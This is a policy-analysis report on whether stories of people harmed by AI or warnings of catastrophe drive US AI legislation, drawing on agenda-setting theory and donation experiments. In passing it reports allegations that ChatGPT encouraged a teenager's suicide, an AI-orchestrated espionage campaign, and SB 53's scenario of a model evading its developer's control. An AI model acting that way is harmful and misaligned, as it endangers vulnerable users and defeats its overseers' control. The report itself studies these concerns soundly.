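# Concrete harm stories and warnings of catastrophe as drivers of AI legislation

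## What counts as a concrete harm story, and what counts as a warning of catastrophe?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, US states have passed several hundred laws that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in some way, while Congress has passed little. Some people argued for such laws by describing a person whom an AI system had already hurt. Others warned that much more capable systems could one day kill a great many people.

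The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its signatories called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared their concern. The statement doesn't mention a specific event or victim, or propose a law.

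In September 2025 Matthew Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a US Senate subcommittee about his son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at sixteen. He described Adam's basketball, family holidays and pranks before detailing his conversations with ChatGPT. He said the chatbot had started as a homework helper, become Adam's closest companion and eventually encouraged his suicide. The family had already sued OpenAI, but no court had yet weighed these allegations. Raine's one request was that OpenAI either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

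### Three differences that need not go together

A *concrete harm story* is an account of harm that AI has already done to a named person or event. A *warning of catastrophe* is a claim, made before any such event, that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The two differ in time (past or future), victim (named or statistical) and scope (one kind of harm or a whole technology). Any of these differences might matter to a legislature. Lawmakers can investigate a past harm but only estimate a future one. A named victim may move people more than a number does. A single kind of harm also suggests what to forbid, while alarm about a whole technology leaves the bill's drafters to work that out.

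Raine's testimony and the extinction statement sit at opposite ends on all three, so the contrast is vivid, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Many other appeals are mixed, and even Raine's is a little mixed. His testimony was very personal, but he also said that thousands of other teenagers could be in similar danger, and he repeated a statistical estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves.

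Biased software has already harmed people, but the victims are hard to identify. American judges have for years consulted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for risk. If such a program treats one group unfairly, the pattern shows up across thousands of scores, and a single defendant can seldom point to it in their own score. By contrast, a warning that AI could help a small group build a biological weapon is about a future event whose victims nobody can name, but it concerns one kind of harm and suggests fairly specific precautions.

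Cyberattacks are the hardest case to classify. In their survey of AI policy, the legal scholars Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on what the company called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The campaign had already happened, but it was also the kind of danger that lawmakers worried about catastrophe have in mind. Spying rarely has an identifiable individual victim, and it need not kill anyone. An incident can therefore be concrete and bear directly on the most capable models, yet give an advocate little to show a legislative committee.

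The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also treats the two concerns as compatible. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, lists misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asks governments to deal with the threat to human existence as well.

### Frontier models and the laws about them

Laws need separate terms from the stories and warnings that prompt them, because a story can lead to a broad law and a warning to a narrow one. A *harm-specific law* targets one kind of AI harm, such as sexual deepfakes (realistic sexual images of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent), faked election material, or chatbots that endanger minors. A *frontier law* puts duties on the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models, because of catastrophic risk.

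California turned these ideas into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Lawmakers knew that computing power was an imperfect stand-in for capability. In the bill's findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they conceded that models behind the frontier might also come to pose catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be necessary.

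"Catastrophic" also has a threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The scenarios include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without "meaningful human oversight", and a model that evades its developer's control. A risk of 51 serious injuries would meet this threshold, though that is far short of extinction. The statute's threshold is therefore much lower than the harm the open letter warned of, and is closer to the scale of an industrial accident, which legislators have long experience of regulating.

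### How a state bill becomes law

Bills follow much the same path across the country. A member introduces a bill, and a committee examines it and may let it die. If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber debates it and votes. In California, most bills need 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The second house then repeats the process. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the first house for agreement, according to the Wisconsin State Legislature's description of its own procedure.

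The bill then goes to the governor, who in California can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes overrides as extremely rare. A company that loses in both chambers can therefore still try to persuade the governor to veto the bill.

Most states work in two-year sessions, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and most legislatures finish the year's business by July. If something terrible happens in August, many of them cannot respond until January.

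### Why the states act, and what could stop them

Congress could settle most of these matters nationally. It did so for one harm in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. Otherwise it has mostly not legislated. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, described federal legislation as stalled while states took up children's chatbots, AI in employment and the prevention of catastrophe. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one AI measure, on electricity bills, that Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections. Meanwhile, California has become a test bed for frontier rules, as Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* puts it.

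Congress can displace state law at any time because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called *preemption*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, courts infer the override, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once.

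President Donald Trump has pushed to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order cannot itself overturn a state law, as JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026* points out; only Congress and the courts can. A year later, the federal effort consisted of the order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take over the House in January 2027. Londono (2026) expects the new members to want AI rules and the president to veto them, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written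 for the libertarian Cato Institute.

Federal preemption threatens state frontier AI laws more than state child safety laws. The December order exempted state rules on child safety, an exception known as a *carve-out*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of a frontier law, but it would leave protections for minors alone. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Even so, state legislators in 2026 had a reason to prefer sponsoring a children's chatbot bill, regardless of how moving the stories were.

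### How much law there is

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the usual figures for 2025, when state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the exact numbers as 1,208 and 144, up from 634 and 99 the year before. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159 laws for 2025, as its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The count depends heavily on what qualifies as an AI law. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 were budget items, some of them for things like wildfire forecasting, and that only 33 regulated the companies that develop or deploy AI.

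That last number matters in the fight over preemption. Technology companies complain of a patchwork of state laws. Jones (2026), writing for an industry association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, warns of fragmented requirements after nearly every state in session introduced AI bills in 2026. Hayden's count suggests that the patchwork is still fairly sparse.

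Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six categories, with the caution that these overlap and leave some harms out.

| Category of harm | Examples | A law that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | A fake photograph of Pope Francis; sexual deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) |
| Bias in automated decisions | Risk scores in sentencing; hiring and credit software | Colorado AI Act of 2024, which the state replaced in 2026 |
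| Privacy and surveillance | Clearview AI's collection of billions of images from the web for face recognition | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act |
| Economic harm and inequality | Automation of jobs; imitation of singers' voices | Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
| Security threats | Phishing emails written by AI; help with biological weapons | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Psychological harm | Chatbots that encourage self-harm in teenagers | California's SB 243 |

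The scheme helps distinguish one "AI law" from another, but its categories don't match the distinction between stories and warnings. It groups frontier laws with phishing. It also puts sexual deepfakes under misinformation, although a woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her is hurt whether or not anybody believes it is real.

Legislatures have passed far more laws on some of the table's categories than on others. MultiState found that 67 of the 144 laws of 2025 dealt with deepfakes, while two were frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots (which keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with the user) and similar products. Only Illinois was then about to add a frontier law.

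### The claim to test

A reader could conclude from numbers like these that stories about people whom AI has hurt get laws passed, that warnings of catastrophe mostly do not, and that anyone who worries about catastrophe should therefore focus on the stories. That conclusion combines separate claims about how quickly laws pass, what causes them to pass, and what else the stories can help get into law, and any one of these claims could be true without the others.

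Sixty-seven laws against two is a difference in volume. To compare speeds, one has to choose a starting date, which is harder for a warning that people have repeated for years than for a death or a faked phone call. The statement of May 2023 is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary starting point.

It is harder to show that a story caused a law, since a law can follow soon after a story without resulting from it. Many deepfake laws penalize people who make or spread the images, and few legislators will defend those people. A frontier law puts duties on some of the richest companies in the world, which have the money to oppose it. Deepfake bills might well have passed sooner than frontier bills even if no victim had testified. Better evidence would come from bills that stalled before an incident and moved after it, or from states that legislated without a case of their own.

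It is unclear whether support for child-safety laws can also help pass rules for frontier models. Legislators might put frontier and child-safety duties in one *bundled bill*, or they might find a second AI law easier to pass after the first. A chatbot law might also satisfy the public's wish for action and leave frontier models unregulated. Curl and Rozenshtein give some reason to doubt bundles, since they think that AI laws work better when lawmakers identify one harm precisely and that states will need many separate bills. Frontier rules may also be able to pass without help from child-safety laws, since the Illinois bill, which requires developers to guard against catastrophe and hire independent auditors, passed the legislature with nearly unanimous support from both parties.

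## Why can one event change the law when years of warnings do not?

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States to find out why government acts on some problems and not others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that major change needs three things at once: a problem that has policymakers' attention, a solution already worked out, and a political situation in which policymakers want to act. This is called *multiple-streams theory*. A warning about AI can bring a problem to policymakers' attention, but it may not lead to a law if no solution is ready or policymakers don't want to act.

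### How the three streams meet

Kingdon called these parts streams because each mostly runs on its own. He took the idea from a 1972 model of decision-making in universities, where people with little time and unclear aims matched problems to whatever solutions were available. Kingdon found that people often start with a remedy and look for a problem to attach it to, instead of noticing a problem, researching it and then choosing a remedy.

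Very few of the many issues competing in the problem stream get attention. Cairney and Jones, who review the theory in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016), describe getting attention as a major achievement that advocates must use quickly, before it shifts. Evaluations of existing programmes and statistics such as the crime rate can attract attention, but often they aren't enough, and the problem needs a push from a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's own experience.

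The policy stream moves much more slowly. Specialists propose ideas, others criticise and rework them, and a few gradually become acceptable. Kingdon called this "softening up". The ideas that survive are technically feasible, fit the values of the people who must approve them, and don't cost too much.

The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. A change of government can transform it suddenly, but smaller events affect it too. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the examples of a newly appointed judge and an argument between parties.

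When the streams meet, a *policy window* opens, and a proposal that has stalled for years can pass. Usually somebody has to bring the streams together. Kingdon called such people *policy entrepreneurs*. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes him as writing that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They may be legislators, officials or campaigners, including the parents of children who have died. Kingdon also thought their power was limited, and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

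The May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI drew attention to a problem but offered no solution. Because the danger had no date, even a legislator who took it seriously could put off acting until the next session.

### Which events change the agenda

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for symbols and personal experiences as well as disasters. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm is concentrated in one place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get.

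Under this definition, an AI system that almost caused a disaster could be a focusing event even if it hurt nobody, so focusing events and concrete harm stories only partly overlap. The faked phone call from President Joe Biden in January 2024 fits the definition well because it had a date and a place and the news spread at once. A teenager's death after months of private conversations fits less well because the public may hear nothing until the family sues, and then the lawsuit draws the attention.

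Birkland's best-known case is the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled millions of gallons of oil. Public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation, and in 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. In Kingdon's terms, the spill brought attention to a problem Congress had already spent years on, and the outrage made further delay politically damaging.

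Part of the Alaskan oil spill's influence came from its setting. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that the same accident in an industrial harbour would have shocked people less than oil-covered animals in the wilderness did. He also questions whether the spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could send such pictures across the country in real time. That may put too much weight on television, since Matejova, in *Silver Linings*, also treats the *Torrey Canyon* and Santa Barbara spills of the late 1960s as turning points in environmental politics.

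The fourteen years of deadlock matter more than the pictures, because Congress had probably done much of the work on the law during those years of argument, before the accident. Birkland thinks events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policy by themselves.

Many events don't lead to new law. School shootings in the United States, for example, get enormous attention but seldom change the law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, attributes this to conflict, in which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other's. The paper also cites research in which windows for policy change tended to open as experience built up, sometimes including events in neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. If AI follows that pattern, the third or fourth similar case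 may matter more than the first, and a state may act on a case from a neighbouring state.

Slow dangers affect lawmaking differently from sudden disasters. When bird flu alarmed health officials in 2005, Birkland distinguished it from the disasters he had studied because people could see a pandemic coming and the evidence would accumulate gradually. Most warnings about advanced AI concern dangers of this kind. The distinction isn't absolute, because swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated so fast that the case numbers had much the same effect as a sudden disaster.

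Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a catastrophe to bring about AI legislation. DeLeo and colleagues compared case numbers for several diseases between 1995 and 2020 with how often *The New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* mentioned them. Covid-19 had a profound effect on both publications. But experts had expected a pandemic, this one was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and it had not produced robust lessons for similar hazards when the study was written. An AI disaster that unfolded over many months might likewise dominate the news without leading to a law like the Oil Pollution Act.

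### What to expect for AI

These findings suggest four conditions under which an AI incident should lead to a law:

- **A draft is ready.** Attention moves faster than drafting, so somebody should have a bill, or an existing law that a short amendment can extend, before the incident happens.
- **Blame is clear.** Advocates need to present the incident as a failure that their bill would have prevented. DeLeo and colleagues note that an event which looks unforeseeable lets officials blame chance. Years of public warnings would make that excuse harder to use after an AI disaster.
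- **The remedy is cheap.** Public interest tends to fade once people see what a solution would cost.
- **No organised opponent blocks it.** Opponents don't have to win the argument, since Birkland observes that they can slow things down until the alarm has passed. The short sessions of most state legislatures help them.

Without these conditions, the likely result is hearings and little else. Neither Kingdon nor Birkland gives this exact list, and "cheap" must mean cheap for whoever could stop the bill. A ban on making fake nudes costs the leading AI companies almost nothing, whereas they would have to pay for any outside auditors the law required them to hire.

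This is a rough coding of the main AI episodes, including SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

| Episode | Problem | Ready solution | Politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Future harm, no event | No | Wide concern, no agreed remedy | Hearings; no federal frontier law |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2023–25 | Real victims, clear culprits | Yes: existing laws on intimate images | Both parties in favour, little industry resistance | TAKE IT DOWN Act; many state laws |
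| Fake Biden call, 2024 | One call, one date | Yes: robocall rules, state election bills | Both parties at risk | Federal ruling on robocalls; state laws |
| Bias in automated decisions, Colorado, 2024 | A statistical pattern, no single event | Yes | Business opposition | A law, which the state replaced in 2026 |
| Frontier bills, California, 2024–25 | Warnings, no disaster | Yes: SB 1047, then the narrower SB 53 | Strong industry opposition, weaker in 2025 | A veto, then a law |
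| Teenagers' deaths, 2024–25 | Named victims, disputed cause | Partly: child-safety rules for social media | Both parties in favour, industry pressure to narrow bills | State chatbot laws; Senate hearing |
| AI-run cyber espionage, 2025 | A real attack, no individual victim | No | Security concern, no agreed remedy | Hearing; no federal law |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each episode ended and will tend to find a "ready solution" wherever a law followed, so the table can illustrate the theory but not confirm it. The cases that fit the theory poorly are the most useful. Colorado and California both passed laws without a focusing event, so such an event isn't necessary. Chatbot laws passed although companies pressed legislatures to weaken them, which suggests that opposition matters less when bereaved parents are asking for the bill. The espionage campaign fits the theory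 best, since it was real and alarming but nobody had an obvious bill to address it.

"Only hearings" is also a weak prediction for Congress, which holds so many hearings on AI and passes so few statutes that the prediction will nearly always come true, whatever the event. The lobbying firm BGR Group found in its *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) that almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing bills on AI. State legislatures pass enough AI laws to allow a proper comparison.

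### What researchers have found about AI law

Very little published work tests these ideas on AI legislation. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied Kingdon's theory between 2014 and 2022. About two-thirds dealt with health, governance or the environment. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, reports that research on how AI reaches the political agenda has been limited so far.

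The most relevant study, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), concerns the years before ChatGPT. The researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also followed the debates behind four AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support in both parties, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation. AI was so new that neither party had claimed the issue, so advocates could choose the policy field in which to present a bill and avoid fields where the parties were already fighting. The researchers call this tactic "subsystem shopping". It became harder as AI became attached to partisan subjects, companies coordinated their lobbying more, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

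This could explain the success of chatbot bills without relying on any particular death. A sponsor who presents a chatbot as a danger to children makes AI a child-safety issue, and both parties like to legislate on child safety. But the study can't show whether incidents matter, because all four of its cases are regulations that passed. The response rate was also low, at about 2%, although the sample resembled state legislators as a whole except for having slightly more Republicans.

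Other researchers have applied Kingdon's streams to government plans. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 US government documents on AI strategy issued between 2016 and 2020. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) sorted the Gulf monarchies' strategies into the same streams. Economic diversification was a typical problem, and new laws or ethics guidelines were the solutions. The rulers' long-term plans drive all three streams in the Gulf, so the American picture of rival groups competing for attention fits poorly there. Neither study follows a bill from an incident to a vote.

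Research on state legislation points to causes that have little to do with events. On the podcast episode *Making AI policy*, Matt Grossmann summarises research by Chinnu Parinandi finding that party alignments and the capacity of state institutions shaped where AI laws appeared. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* examines what encourages or holds back the introduction of AI bills, using every state AI bill from January 2023 to October 2025. But bills are easy to introduce, so a count of introductions may mostly reflect which legislators wanted to be seen to respond. A direct test of whether events change the law would code incidents as well as bills, including incidents that no legislation followed.

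### Does the theory explain too much?

An obvious objection to the theory is that one can always find an open window after a law has passed. Birkland concedes this about his own work, which he calls "entirely retrodictive", because observers learn how much an event mattered only by watching what follows. Cairney and Jones add that the theory is easy to pick up and that most studies use it superficially. They examined 41 studies that a leading scholar of the theory had chosen as good examples of its use, and found that few engaged seriously with wider policy research.

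Kingdon's followers have replied by agreeing on hypotheses and testing them across many cases. For instance, Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2021) systematically compared cases from 20 countries in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*. Such comparisons make it harder to tell a convenient story about a single law, but they don't yet let anyone forecast which AI incident will produce the next law. To make that forecast, researchers would have to fix their coding rules before an incident and set a deadline for its effects. Birkland's earlier work looked for effects within two years, which would be a reasonable deadline.

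Advocates also help decide what counts as an event. In 2020 a Twitter user posted what he called a "horrible experiment", which showed racial bias in the way the site automatically cropped photographs. Other users joined in, and Twitter dropped the algorithm. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, uses the case to argue that people construct AI incidents through their behaviour online. Here, users turned an existing bias into an incident by posting about it. Record-keepers also choose what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts cases in which a system "very nearly" caused harm, while another repository includes events that could cause harm.

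Birkland answers this objection by separating the event from its meaning. Nobody in the oil debate could choose when a ship would wreck, and the oil was on the water whether or not campaigners drew attention to it. He now accepts, though, that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them whatever meaning suits its aims. The objection is stronger for AI than for oil spills because so much of the harm happens in private. If hundreds of families have similar stories and one finds a lawyer and a reporter, the timing of the "event" depends partly on the people who want the law.

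Elections also open policy windows, and they do so on a schedule. Kingdon's theory accounts for this, because a new government changes the politics stream without any disaster. But elections make it harder to show that harm stories drive AI law. A state might pass a chatbot bill the spring after a teenager's death because of the death, or because voters had replaced the committee's chair the previous November. Comparing bills can help separate the two explanations. New members who favour regulation should improve the chances of AI bills generally, including those on hiring software and frontier models, while a death linked to a chatbot should mainly help chatbot bills.

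## Do people respond more to a named victim than to talk of extinction?

Kingdon's theory explains what can happen once a problem has people's attention, but not why a death would get more attention than a forecast. A possible explanation from psychology is the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to help a specific person more than anonymous or statistical ones. If the effect is large, a grieving parent should have an advantage over a scientist who estimates the probability of a catastrophe, regardless of the merits of the bills they support.

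### The original experiments

The usual example is Jessica McClure, a baby who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if donors had spent it on preventive health care. But donors knew Jessica's name and age, the danger to her was certain, and she was the only person in danger, so the case can't show which of these led them to give.

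Small and Loewenstein designed an experiment in which donors learned nothing about the victim except a number. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then made half of them draw cards that took the money away. Each student who had kept the tokens could share them with one who had lost them. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others. About the same proportion of each group gave something, so drawing the number first increased how much people gave rather than how many gave.

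They then tested the idea on 234 people in Pittsburgh, who had each earned $5 by filling in a survey. A letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, described four needy families and asked for a donation. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get a house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. The average gift was $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

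In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic asked 121 people on a university campus to give some of the $5 they had just earned to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and a short description of a hungry girl, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people. Half the participants first read a brief lesson on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help a specific person than to help a statistical group. Without the lesson, those shown the girl gave $2.83 on average and those given statistics gave $1.17. With the lesson, the average gift fell to $1.36 among those shown the girl and hardly changed among those given statistics.

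In another of their experiments, adding the statistics to the girl's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Advocates for AI laws often combine a victim's story with statistics, as Matthew Raine did in his Senate testimony. If senators responded as the donors did, his testimony would have been more effective without the statistic.

### Why the effect is probably small

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifiability and helping, which means identifiability accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or when appeals had features such as a photograph of a poor child, a victim with little responsibility for the need, or a request for money. These conditions roughly match a charity advertisement. The case of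 a teenager harmed by a chatbot meets some of them, but parents who testify at a hearing are asking for a law rather than money.

Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies and corrected for this bias in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), the estimate fell to 0.002. They also ran their own version of the 2006 donation experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat that study and records it as failed.

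Their statistical method averages the results of many models, including some that assume an effect of exactly zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this can pull the estimate down even when a real effect exists, which is a good reason not to treat 0.002 as proof that there is no effect. But the failed replication and the largest original studies don't depend on this method. One of those original studies had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

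Stories may still change how people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes experiments in which identifying a victim raised people's emotions but mostly not the amount they were willing to donate. In one, a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer stirred more emotion than a description of the hospital's work, but those who read it offered less money.

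Donations are a poor measure of political support. Research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare policies less after a story about one poor person than after statistics about poverty. A story can lead the audience to hold the people in it responsible. After a teenager's death, for example, some people might blame the parents for not watching more closely.

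Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, showed 924 Americans an appeal about one poor single mother, five of them, millions of them, or one alongside the millions. They then asked participants about giving money, volunteering and supporting three possible bills in Congress. The number of victims had no detectable effect on any of these responses, but participants were more willing to volunteer and to support the bills when the mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya.

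Hart and colleagues also suspected that the 2006 experiment had varied more than the number of victims. The appeal for one girl included a picture and a story, while the appeal for the statistical victims had only bullet points. So they ran a second experiment, with 1,085 people, in which the appeals for one girl and for many victims had nearly identical wording, and again found no difference.

These experiments had samples too small to detect an effect of 0.05, so an effect that small remains possible. They also used short written appeals from strangers, and a father who testifies in person after weeks of news coverage may affect people in ways that a leaflet can't. But psychologists haven't established that the identifiable victim effect is strong, so citing it isn't enough to explain the success of harm-specific laws.

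### What happens when the subject is AI

The largest experiments on AI risk tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

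Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. A third read about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

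The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which they rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

There was little sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the third.

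Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which probably contributed to the lower rating for existential risks, since many people who worry about extinction expect it later. None of the "immediate" risks had to involve a named person, and an article about biased software is closer to a statistic than to Raine's testimony. The experiments suggest that campaigns about present and future harms need not compete for the public's concern, but they don't compare a concrete harm story with a warning of catastrophe.

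In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want more public pressure for AI regulation, including rules to prevent extinction. They had no motive to belittle that danger, but Seismic had already published a report built around people's everyday concerns, and the study could support that approach.

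An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

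This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade, or whether the extinction messages worked better than no message. The details also complicate the paper's title. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and older people, even though they concern a catastrophe. Mental health did poorly, largely because of one message written as a personal story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People seem to have preferred familiar subjects to remote ones, but this doesn't show that they prefer stories about victims to warnings.

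The evidence on named victims came from the accompanying focus groups. Participants repeatedly mentioned Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who had also died by suicide, as examples of the worst that could happen. The messages about children were also the most consistent, with all three doing about equally well. By contrast, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of politics and often felt responsible for their own retraining. A theme can therefore win a message test without leading people to demand a law.

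Trippenbach and colleagues support their argument with a June 2025 survey by Seismic of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place before the news of Adam Raine's death, the most famous case, so that case may have given parents an example of a fear they already had.

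Google searches give a rough idea of what the case added. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly with the May 2023 statement but stayed low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023 after news of a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 after news of Setzer's, and in August 2025 after news of Raine's. The last rise was by far the largest, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose with it.

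The timing is suggestive, but this is only one episode. California's legislature was finishing work on SB 53 and a chatbot bill in the same weeks, which may have led some people to search for news about regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data volatile and a limited measure of public interest. They are also cautious about their psychological explanations, which include people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. They inferred these from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

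### Message tests in 2026

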